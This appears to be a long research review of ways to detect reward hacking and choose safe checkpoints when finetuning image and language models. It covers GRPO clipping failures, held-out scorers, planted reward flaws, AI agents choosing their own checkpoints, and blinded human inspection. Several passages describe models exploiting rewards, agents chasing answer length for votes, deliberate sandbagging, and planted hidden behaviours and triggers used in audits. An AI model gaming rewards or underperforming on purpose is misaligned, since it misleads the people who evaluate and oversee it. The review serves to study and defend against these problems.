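Liang and colleagues found that a KL penalty mainly changes how soon reward hacking begins. In their image models, the timing also varied with the reward. When a rule such as GenEval set the score, shortcuts could appear very early and were usually severe. Preference scorers more often pushed the model towards a few recurring styles and colours. A single distance limit would have to work for both kinds of reward.

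A little evidence suggests that the KL penalty still protects something. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) tested several models finetuned with Flow-GRPO, using prompts they had not seen in training. One model trained without the penalty was less accurate, but this was a single run, so other differences could explain the result.

GRPO training produces a second number that developers could watch. For each denoising step, GRPO divides the updated model's probability of taking that step by the probability under the version that generated the image. Developers choose a small number ε, and GRPO stops pushing the model further in the same direction if this ratio rises above 1 + ε for a high-scoring image or falls below 1 − ε for a low-scoring one. This limit, called clipping, keeps a few images from changing the model too much.

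Wang, Liang and colleagues found that the upper limit in this safeguard had failed in Flow-GRPO. For image generators, the logarithm of the ratio is −s²/2 − sz, where s is how far the update has moved the step, relative to the noise added there, and z is random noise that averages zero. Over many images the sz term cancels out but −s²/2 remains, so the typical ratio is below 1 and keeps falling as the model changes. In the run they examined, the ratio never reached the upper limit, but it often reached the lower limit at the last denoising step. High-scoring images could therefore keep changing the model without being stopped by the upper limit.

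Watching for this imbalance would take almost no extra work. But the imbalance shows that a safeguard has failed, not that the pictures have got worse. The paper's method, GRPO-Guard, rescales the ratios so that both limits work, but the pictures still got worse under some rewards, though less than without it.

### A scorer kept out of training

A held-out evaluator is a scorer that developers keep out of training and use only to check the result. If the reward rises while the held-out score falls, the model has probably started to exploit the reward. Black and colleagues detected DDPO's overoptimization on the wolf prompt this way.

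Wang, Liang and colleagues combined three such scorers: HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. They divided each score by the original model's score and averaged the results, so a composite of 1 means no change. The table shows their results from finetuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three different rewards.

| Reward used in training | Flow-GRPO's score on that reward, before and after | Composite after Flow-GRPO | Composite after GRPO-Guard |
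|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.63 → 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Legible text | 0.58 → 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| PickScore | 21.5 → 23.1 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

The composite gave a useful warning for the first two rewards. Both rewards check something narrow, while the composite measures general image quality, so training on either reward did not also train the model to score well on the composite. On these two tasks, people comparing 100 pairs of images agreed with the composite and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's overall quality to that of the older methods.

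With PickScore as the reward, the composite improved by 16%, so a developer watching it would have continued training. Yet the finetuned model produced nearly the same face from every seed and people with distorted bodies. Earlier work helps explain why the composite missed both problems. Scores calculated for one image at a time can't detect repetition across images, and in Hong and colleagues' test, HPSv2 did no better than chance at telling clean images from flawed ones.

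*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the same combination of method and reward, comparing Stable Diffusion 3 before and after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore. Human judges found the finetuned images more attractive but lower in quality. The composite may therefore have reflected a real improvement, but it was misleading as a sign that nothing had got worse.

Any stopping threshold on the composite also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. ImageReward is trained on comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary, and so is any percentage calculated by dividing by its score. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score wouldn't change how it ranks images, but it would raise the composite for the legible-text run from 0.88 to about 0.92. A rule that ended training when the composite fell below 0.9 would have stopped that run on the original scale but not on the shifted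 one. Watching the three scores separately avoids this problem and also keeps a large gain on one from hiding a loss on another.

### Comparing outputs with references

Mao and colleagues use the reward model's average score on high-quality reference images as a threshold, which doesn't depend on the original model's score. When generated images score higher on average than the references, the researchers treat this as a sign of possible reward hacking.

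The idea is that if a scorer rates a finetuned model's pictures above excellent reference pictures, the model is probably exploiting flaws in the scorer. For references, the experiments used eight pictures per prompt from Qwen-Image, another image generator, rather than photographs.

Training also continues after the alarm. The alarm triggers a round in which the reward model learns to score the references high and the generated images low, and the image generator then trains against the corrected reward. This works only when the reward is a model that can learn. When the reward is a fixed rule, such as checking the text in a picture, Mao and colleagues add a second reward for similarity to the references.

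How well the alarm works depends on how accurately the scorer rates the references, and Mao and colleagues observed that existing reward models gave many good references low scores. Suppose a scorer gives the original model's images an average of 55 and the references 60, when an accurate average for the references would be 80. The alarm will go off as soon as the model passes 60, even if all of its progress so far is real. If the scorer rates the references too highly, the model can exploit the scorer for a long time without setting off the alarm. The alarm will also go off if the model becomes better than Qwen-Image.

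A false alarm is fairly harmless if it only triggers retraining of the reward model, since the extra training may improve the scorer anyway, but it would be a real loss if it ended a run. Human evaluations of the method were favourable. With the text reward, for example, people preferred its images to Flow-GRPO's for aesthetics 85.3% of the time. But these evaluations tested the whole method, so they don't show how often the alarm was right. Mao and colleagues also report that some of PickScore's bias against image quality remained after retraining.

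### Two judges and a human recount

Bhatnagar's study shows how far two reasonable judges can disagree about the same pictures. It compared two ways of getting an image that matches its prompt. One took a single image from a public version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium finetuned on GenEval with Flow-GRPO. The other, best-of-16, generated 16 images with the original model and used a vision-language model to keep the one it rated most likely to match.

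Both methods received 398 new prompts written in GenEval's style, and two automatic judges checked the results:

- The detector judge found objects with OWLv2, a detector that had played no part in training, and applied GenEval's rules for counts, colours and positions.
- The vision-language judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about each part of the prompt.

Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar decided to count a picture as correct only if both judges passed it. By that rule, best-of-16 was 9.3 percentage points behind the finetuned model. When each judge was used alone, best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind with the detector judge but 2.0 points ahead with the vision-language judge, a lead small enough to be chance.

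Bhatnagar then had three labellers, none of them an author, judge two images for each prompt without knowing which method had made them. The first three rows below cover the same 796 images. For the last row, two of the labellers repeated the check on newly drawn images.

| Judge | Best-of-16 correct | Finetuned model correct | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 (−10.3 to −0.8) |
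| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 (−15.6 to −6.0) |
| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 (−3.3 to +4.3) |
| People, second check | 71.1% | 77.6% | −6.5 (−11.1 to −2.0) |

The finetuned model was ahead by about half as much as the detector judge had reported. The vision-language judge had detected no gap.

The labels also show how each judge went wrong. The vision-language judge passed 95.0% of the correct images from both methods, but it also passed 34.7% of the incorrect images from best-of-16 and 18.8% of those from the finetuned model. Its overall pass rate was therefore 0.704 × 95.0% + 0.296 × 34.7%, or about 77%, for best-of-16, and 0.759 × 95.0% + 0.241 × 18.8%, also about 77%, for the finetuned model. The extra false passes for best-of-16 canceled out the finetuned model's real lead in correct images, 75.9% to 70.4%.

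A vision-language model had already chosen each best-of-16 image over 15 others, which may explain those false passes. The wrong images it chose tended to have errors that such models overlook. In one, a mouse was in a bowl when it should have been elsewhere. Two other vision-language judges made the same kind of mistake, although one came from a different model family and the other was four times as large. Replacing a judge with a larger one of the same type may therefore not help.

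The detector judge erred in the other direction. It passed 89.7% of the finetuned model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct best-of-16 images, and most of the difference came from prompts that specified colours. The judge used the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward, so the finetuned model had learned to draw colours that this classifier recognizes. The shared classifier can't fully explain the imbalance, which remained when Bhatnagar substituted a classifier trained elsewhere. The GenEval reward was even more lopsided. On the prompts it could score, it and the official GenEval code reported gaps of 10 to 17 points, while people saw gaps of 6 or 7.

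A detector that had never been used in training still favoured the model trained on a detector. If a scorer works in much the same way as the reward, a developer who uses it to follow a run would see more progress than people would, and might train for too long, even if the scorer was kept out of training. Bhatnagar worked with finished public models, so the study doesn't measure how many steps too late such a developer would stop.

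The average also combined two very different results. On the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object to the left of another, people found the finetuned model 37 points ahead of best-of-16. On the other 319, best-of-16 was about 2 points ahead, which could easily be chance. Any single score for the whole set depends on how many position prompts it contains, and so would a stopping rule based on that score.

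Checking the judges took a lot of labelling. Bhatnagar's original plan called for people to compare only 80 prompts, and on those the difference was −1.3 points, with an interval from −8.8 to +6.3. A sample that small can't reliably show a gap of 5 or 6 points. The labellers made 6,371 judgments over the whole study. They agreed closely where their work overlapped, but most images had only one label, and they judged whether a picture matched its prompt, not whether it looked good.

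Bhatnagar recommends either using a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the system that selected the images, or checking the selected images by hand. The first option takes less work, but someone still needs human labels to find out whether the judge is different enough.

### Finding the start of hacking in text

For text, the hardest part of testing a stopping signal is knowing when hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting a flaw in the reward themselves. In rubric-based training, a language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria. The team added 0.5 to this score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as a favoured word, a friendly closing phrase or praise for itself.

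They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in eight such runs on general instructions or medical questions. In six, the model began to exploit the bonus. The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the bonus had raised the average score by a set amount and a set share of the top-scoring answers had the planted feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

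Exploitation started between step 68 and step 478, depending on the feature. It started soonest for features that already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with those answers. It started latest for self-praise.

Even when the flaw was fully known, it sometimes had no precise starting point. In a run that rewarded answers with a three-part structure, the 12 combinations gave starting points from step 301 to step 443. The habit spread gradually, so no measure could give a precise stopping point for that run.

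Wang, Hao and colleagues used the judge's score without the bonus as their measure of true quality. To validate it, two of them divided up the model's answers from 24 evaluation steps and scored them by the judge's criteria. The judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

That is fairly close, but an average error doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low. If the judge scored answers with the planted feature slightly too high, it would understate the decline in quality, and the average error would look the same as if the errors were random. Errors in the quality score could also shift the dates, because that score partly determines which answers count as top-scoring.

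The researchers then built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training log and looks for the start of hacking. It could see the prompts, criteria, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It worked roughly as a careful person might:

1. It compared answers from early and late in the run and looked for a habit that had become common.
2. It counted how often the habit appeared at several points in between.
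3. It narrowed the search to the stretch where the habit was spreading, and read answers there more closely.

The best version found the start of the hacking in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps, and cost about five cents a run. A simpler monitor checked three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing steps, and missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Giving it the scores as well didn't help. An answer that ends by inviting the reader to "feel free" to ask more looks normal on its own, and becomes suspicious only when most answers end that way.

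The search can fail. An earlier version of the agent compared the first and last checkpoints and correctly concluded that the model had been hacking, but it dated the start to step 631 instead of step 116. A developer who trusted that date would have kept a checkpoint from long after the hacking began.

These results are promising for choosing a checkpoint after a run, but less so for deciding when to stop one. The agent had the whole log, including later steps where the habit was obvious, which a developer wouldn't have during the run. All six test runs contained hacking, and the two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus were left out, so the agent's false alarm rate is unknown. Each run also had a single flaw that left visible traces in the wording, while a real judge may have several subtler ones.

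A standard benchmark would not have been a good substitute for human eyeballing. After training with the self-praise bonus on general instructions, the model's score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions, fell from 31.7 to 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, its score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. A model trained without any bonus did better on IFBench but scored only 8.5 on Arena-Hard. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores for the same habits that the planted bonus rewarded. If so, that bias led Arena-Hard to rank the two models in the wrong order.

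### AI agents that choose their own checkpoints

AI agents now make some of these decisions. In autumn 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (*RSI Arena*) had ten leading AI models each turn the same NVIDIA base model into a good assistant. Each agent had up to six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for its own model calls. It chose the training data, the methods and the checkpoint to submit.

The agents selected checkpoints with tests they had written or assembled, which ranged from 8 prompts to 1,400 questions. Some had sensible rules. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, switched to a new model only if that model won at least two of three tests. GPT-6 Astra found benchmark questions in its training data, removed them and started again from the base model.

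Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the clearest example of an automatic decision to stop. After 12 hours, the model it was training answered 59 of 60 test questions correctly, and Gemini ended the project with 981 GPU-hours unused. The test had 30 school-level mathematics problems, 20 short programming tasks and 10 checks on following instructions. Because only one answer was still wrong, the test could no longer show whether further training helped. On the researchers' own benchmarks, the model had closed a median of 41% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's finished assistant.

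The test was a poor guide to quality, but stopping may have been reasonable. In blind comparisons, people rated Gemini's model above those of two agents that had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours, though the margins of error overlap. Across all ten agents, those that used more computing time didn't produce better-rated models. Much of the extra time went to memory errors, queues and experiments the agents never submitted.

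Other agents had the same trouble with tests that were too easy or too small. Muse Spark 1.3 submitted a model that got 96 of 98 questions right. The model was by far the best of the ten on a competition mathematics exam, yet it came eighth in people's ratings. In 8.6% of its answers, it reasoned for so long that it reached the limit before giving a reply, and the arena had to ask it for one. A short test of correct answers would not reveal that problem.

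In a second stage, each agent received between 213 and 276 human comparisons involving its model and had three more days to improve it. The new model Muse Spark chose scored 66 out of 68 on Muse Spark's own test, as did five other candidates. GPT-6 Astra compared its new model with the old one on 43 conversations it had set aside, judging them itself without knowing which model was which. The new model won 20, lost 13 and tied 10. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

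The votes also gave the agents a new proxy to exploit. In the first stage, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its training to encourage longer answers. Another chose checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

The change in DeepSeek's model is hard to call simply hacking. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its rating relative to NVIDIA's assistant rose by 172 points, even after the researchers adjusted for length and formatting. Its benchmark progress rose by only 4 points. But its first version had often given answers too short to be useful, so much of the change may have been a real improvement.

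Eight of the ten agents improved their ratings relative to NVIDIA's assistant in the second stage. Huang and colleagues caution that the agents also had extra time and computing power, so the votes may not account for all of the improvement. They list the agents' narrow tests among the practical things to improve.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the largest gap between what its test measured and what had changed. In the second stage, it selected its model by accuracy on mathematics problems, which was already nearly perfect. People rated the new model higher than the old one. But on a science benchmark, 1,435 of the new model's 1,584 answers lacked the final line that the scoring program reads, compared with 80 before. Its score for giving useful help with harmful requests, where lower is safer, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Someone who knew the final line was required would have had a 99% chance of seeing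 it missing by reading two of the science answers. The increase in harmful help would have shown up only if someone had thought to send the model harmful requests.

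## What makes human inspection more reliable?

Developers can make human inspection more reliable by hiding which checkpoint produced each output, writing the selection rule before anyone looks at the outputs, and helping inspectors find faults. Hiding the source takes almost no work and removes a bias that inspecting more samples can't remove. Help from AI models is less dependable because it leads inspectors to find more faults but also to accept some of the models' mistakes.

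### Hide the source and shuffle the order

A label can change which of two texts people prefer. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one short anecdote in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 of these and asked 556 people whether Queneau's or GPT-4's passage better matched each style. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. They chose it 47.8% of the time with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped, a difference of 13.7 points. Labels shifted the choices of 13 AI models by 34.3 points, so automatic judges need blinding too.

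*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports a similar effect. When people compared reworded texts, they preferred the AI's version 51.2% of the time without labels and 68.4% of the time when it was wrongly labeled as human-written.

Neither study tested labels such as "step 5,000" or "our method", which may influence people less than "AI-generated" does. But neighbouring checkpoints differ so little that a small bias matters. A bias one third the size of the swing Haverals and Martin measured would be nearly as large as the 5-point lead that takes almost 800 comparisons to confirm.

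People also tend to overrate their own work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that contractors who reviewed code typically rated their own comments higher than independent raters did. In their evaluation, the researchers hid the source of each comment and let nobody rate their own. A developer can hide which checkpoint is which with a short script that gives them neutral names, though a judge may still recognize a familiar style.

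Presentation order can matter as much as labels, at least for AI judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines runs in which language models compared each pair of texts in both orders. In the median run, order decided the result for 40% of the pairs.

Suppose a judge always picks the first output in 40% of pairs and judges the rest on merit. If the new checkpoint always comes first and is no better than the old one, it will still win 70% of comparisons (40% plus half of the remaining 60%). Showing every pair in both orders corrects this bias, but 40% of the pairs still give no information about quality. Confirming a 60% win rate would therefore take about 327 pairs with this judge instead of 196. People may be less sensitive to order, but randomizing it is easy. Both checkpoints should also get the same prompts, settings and, for images, seeds.

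### Write the rule first

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, adopted a fixed selection rule to avoid "hand-picked bias". They trained language models to understand implied meanings, such as that someone who calls a town a chimney means it is dirty. The main reward came from a judge, an untuned copy of the model, which decided whether each answer matched a reference answer. They saved a checkpoint after every update and chose among them as follows:

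1. They generated a new set of questions, with 100 for each of six kinds of implied meaning, and removed any that appeared in the training data.
2. Every checkpoint answered the same questions once, with random variation switched off.
3. The judge marked the answers, and the checkpoint with the most correct answers won. Exact ties went to the later checkpoint.

This rule selects a checkpoint without relying on taste or on the paper's test benchmarks. The selected checkpoints of two Qwen3 models beat their starting models by an average of about 5.4 and 5.5 points on three benchmarks with known answers, so the rule evidently didn't pick badly damaged ones.

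The judge that chose the checkpoint had also supplied the reward, so it couldn't detect a model that had learned to exploit its mistakes. When Park and colleagues compared the judge with people on 100 answers, people rejected 22% of the answers it accepted.

The tie-break has the same weakness. When a model can exploit the reward, the earlier checkpoint is safer because it has had less time to learn how, but Park and colleagues call the later checkpoint more conservative because it has received more of the training signal.

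The procedure would work better with a different measure, such as blind human preference. The rule should also cover the case where no checkpoint qualifies, which required the Agaram team to make an exception.

In a separate part of the study, Park and colleagues checked whether insiders judged differently from an outsider. Two team members and one external reader sorted the models' mistakes into categories without knowing which model had made them. The two insiders agreed with each other on 83.8% of labels. The outsider agreed with one insider on 80.0% and the other on 87.7%, which is almost the same on average. This suggests that insiders sort mistakes much as an outsider does, but it doesn't show that they would be equally fair in judging which model is best.

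### Let a model suggest faults

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model trained to criticize summaries of long passages could help people find faults in them. Labelers looked for faults either alone or with eight suggestions from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Labelers who saw the suggestions found about 50% more faults and took only slightly longer.

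More objections aren't useful if they are wrong, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw. The writers then checked whether the labelers had found the flaw and whether their other objections were valid.

| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of objections that were valid | 73% | 71% |

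The suggestions hardly changed the share of objections that were valid. But because labelers raised more objections, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Even with help, labelers missed more than half of the deliberate flaws.

McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out bugs. Contractors hid bugs in programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the programs, typically for about 50 minutes each. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than the human reviewers did, but it also reported many more trivial or imaginary problems. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. They raised false alarms more often than people working alone, but less often than CriticGPT did.

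CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that gap may come from persuasion, and the answers CriticGPT flagged were probably worse to begin with. About three quarters of the flags led to no substantial change in rating, so a flag is a reason to recheck an output but isn't enough to reject it.

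### Show the evidence before the verdict

Newer studies address the harder problem of how to help people when the AI helper may be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while the majority view of several people was right on 80.6%.

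People labeled 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident correctly, while the AI got 60.5% right. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help for people checking sentences. Search results and selected quotations worked best, raising the average person's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better on sentences the AI had judged correctly, but significantly worse than unaided people on those it had misjudged. With quotations and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

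In a later round, quotations no longer helped significantly, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% at the start. The pool of raters had more practice by then, and weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a developer's experienced inspectors may gain less from this help than newcomers do.

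*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains on a wider range of questions. On the items where GPT-5-mini was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so most of the gain only brought people level with it. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right, but didn't improve significantly where it was wrong.

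Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with reading and factual questions but not at all with detecting deception. They think the smaller questions were about the subject of the conversation rather than whether the AI was being deceptive. Similarly, an inspector who checks an answer one claim at a time might find every claim accurate and miss that the answer as a whole is flattery.

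Another kind of help is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. On related topics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily have been chance. Jain and colleagues tried a single round of opposing arguments and found no benefit. Debate may need more rounds, or questions on which the models know much more than the judge.

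When people inspect checkpoints, it is probably safest to have them record their own verdict before showing them possible faults and the supporting passages. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they made a decision before seeing it.

### Look for a particular fault

Inspectors also need to know where to look. Researchers study this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone who doesn't know what it is to find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behaviour. An AI agent then tried to uncover it using different sets of tools. The most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had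 planted the behaviour, so a method that works on one set of models may fail on another.

Human teams are harder to test because a team can't repeat a blind search once it knows the answer. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a single team searched ten models for sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team is too few to estimate how often such a search would succeed. Several techniques looked promising only after the team had learned which models were sandbagging, which is much weaker evidence than success in a blind search. The researchers still considered people better than automated agents at this kind of search.

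A model's own account of its training can supply leads. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed a method that needs the finetuned model and its training data:

1. They run the model on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and record its internal activity just before it answers. They treat the average difference as a sign of what training taught it.
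2. They train a small LoRA addition that keeps this difference active while the model answers general questions about itself. A second term in the training keeps the model describing the behaviour instead of performing it.
3. They ask questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?"

The method produced correct reports for all seven hidden behaviours tested. One report, from a model that had learned to slip poison into fish recipes, mentioned "adding a dash of danger to my replies". But across all the tests, 29% of responses described a distinctive behaviour the model didn't have, compared with 59% for an earlier method. Inspectors can't tell true reports from false ones by reading them, so they have to test each one by prompting the model.

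Kutsyk and Zieliński also tried the method on five checkpoints of a model that was learning to switch to French after a secret trigger. At most 8% of their questions led to a correct report at the two checkpoints where the habit was weak or absent, compared with more than half at the three where it was strong. The method might help show when a fault developed during training. But these models learned from fixed examples, and nobody has yet shown that the method works after reward finetuning.

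In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) look for flaws in the reward itself. They keep the model's weights fixed while a second model reads some of its attempts and their scores, rewrites its instructions to raise the score, and repeats. If the reward has a loophole, the instructions often end up describing it in plain English.

In one task, the reward favoured agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user seemed to trust AI. The optimized instructions usually stated this strategy, while a model trained on the same reward by reinforcement learning rarely mentioned it in its written reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts, so a developer could optimize instructions before paying for a full training run. To examine an existing checkpoint, the developer can show the second model that checkpoint's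 answers and have it infer instructions that would reproduce them.

The method can miss problems. In two of the three tasks, no set of instructions scored as high as reinforcement learning, so the model may learn exploits in training that the instructions don't describe. The instructions may also leave out faults the model had before training. An AI monitor did most of the reading, and Biddulph and Carroll tested only simple exploits with one small model.

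Inspectors can also find possible problems by comparing many outputs at once, which is how Chandna and colleagues noticed the repeated answer letter. A developer could list the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most from the starting model, with a few examples of each. Someone still has to read the examples, because if 10,000 words were compared at the usual 5% significance level, about 500 would be flagged by chance.

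### A protocol for 20 checkpoints

The following procedure combines these methods, though none of the studies tested them all together. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints of a chat model and wants to choose one to replace the current model. An average answer has 500 tokens and takes a minute and a half to read.

1. Before reading any outputs, the team writes down the prompts, the settings, the tests a checkpoint must pass, the rule for choosing and what happens if none qualifies. It also names the person who can block the release.
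2. Automatic tests screen all 20 checkpoints, using measures as different from the reward as possible. The team keeps three that pass and come from well-separated points in the run. Any AI judge sees each pair in both orders.
3. At least ten people compare each finalist with the current model, making 200 comparisons per finalist. They see neutral names and a random order. The finalist with the highest win rate goes forward, but if another is within 5 points, the earlier checkpoint does. This takes 30 hours of reading.
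4. People compare the chosen finalist with the current model another 200 times on new prompts, because its first win rate was probably inflated by luck. This takes 10 hours.
5. Inspectors read 29 answers in each of ten groups chosen to expose likely faults, such as flattery, harmful requests or any loophole that prompt optimization revealed. They record their own verdict before seeing a model's suggestions. This takes about 7 hours.
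6. Five people spend two hours each using the finalist and the current model however they like, without knowing which is which. They write down anything that bothers them about either.
7. The named person reads the results and the concerns, then approves or blocks the release and records why.

The total is about 57 hours. Reading 100 answers from each of the 20 checkpoints would take 50 hours and give much less evidence about which one to release. With 200 comparisons, the team can reliably detect a win rate of about 60%. If the finalists' win rates against the current model are closer to 50% than that, the team will probably have to use the fallback in the written rule.

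The evidence is strongest for hiding labels in the third step, though it comes from studies of labels that identify text as human or AI-written. Studies also support showing AI judges the outputs in both orders and giving people suggestions with evidence, but they didn't test these methods for choosing checkpoints. Automatic screening has worked in some finished runs and misled developers in others. AuditBench supports using varied prompts in the fifth step, but an AI agent did the searching, not a person. The only support for free exploration and the power to block comes from individual cases, such as SmolLM3 and the GPT-4o update. The 5-point margin, the ten groups and the two hours are judgment calls.

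Using both models in the sixth step gives the team some idea of how often its testers raise false alarms. If four of the five testers say the finalist feels off and four say the same about the current model, the team learns little about the finalist from their unease.

A single objection should lead to a targeted test, even if nobody can fully explain it. Suppose one tester finds the finalist too agreeable. The team gives the finalist and the current model 50 prompts about bad plans. If the current model praises 5 of the plans and the finalist praises 20, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The named person can then block the finalist and send the runner-up through the fourth, fifth and sixth steps.

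If the test finds nothing, the named person still has to decide how seriously to take the tester's objection. That person shouldn't be responsible for meeting the launch date. They should also record every objection, including those they overrule, and note later whether it proved right, so the team learns how far to trust its testers.
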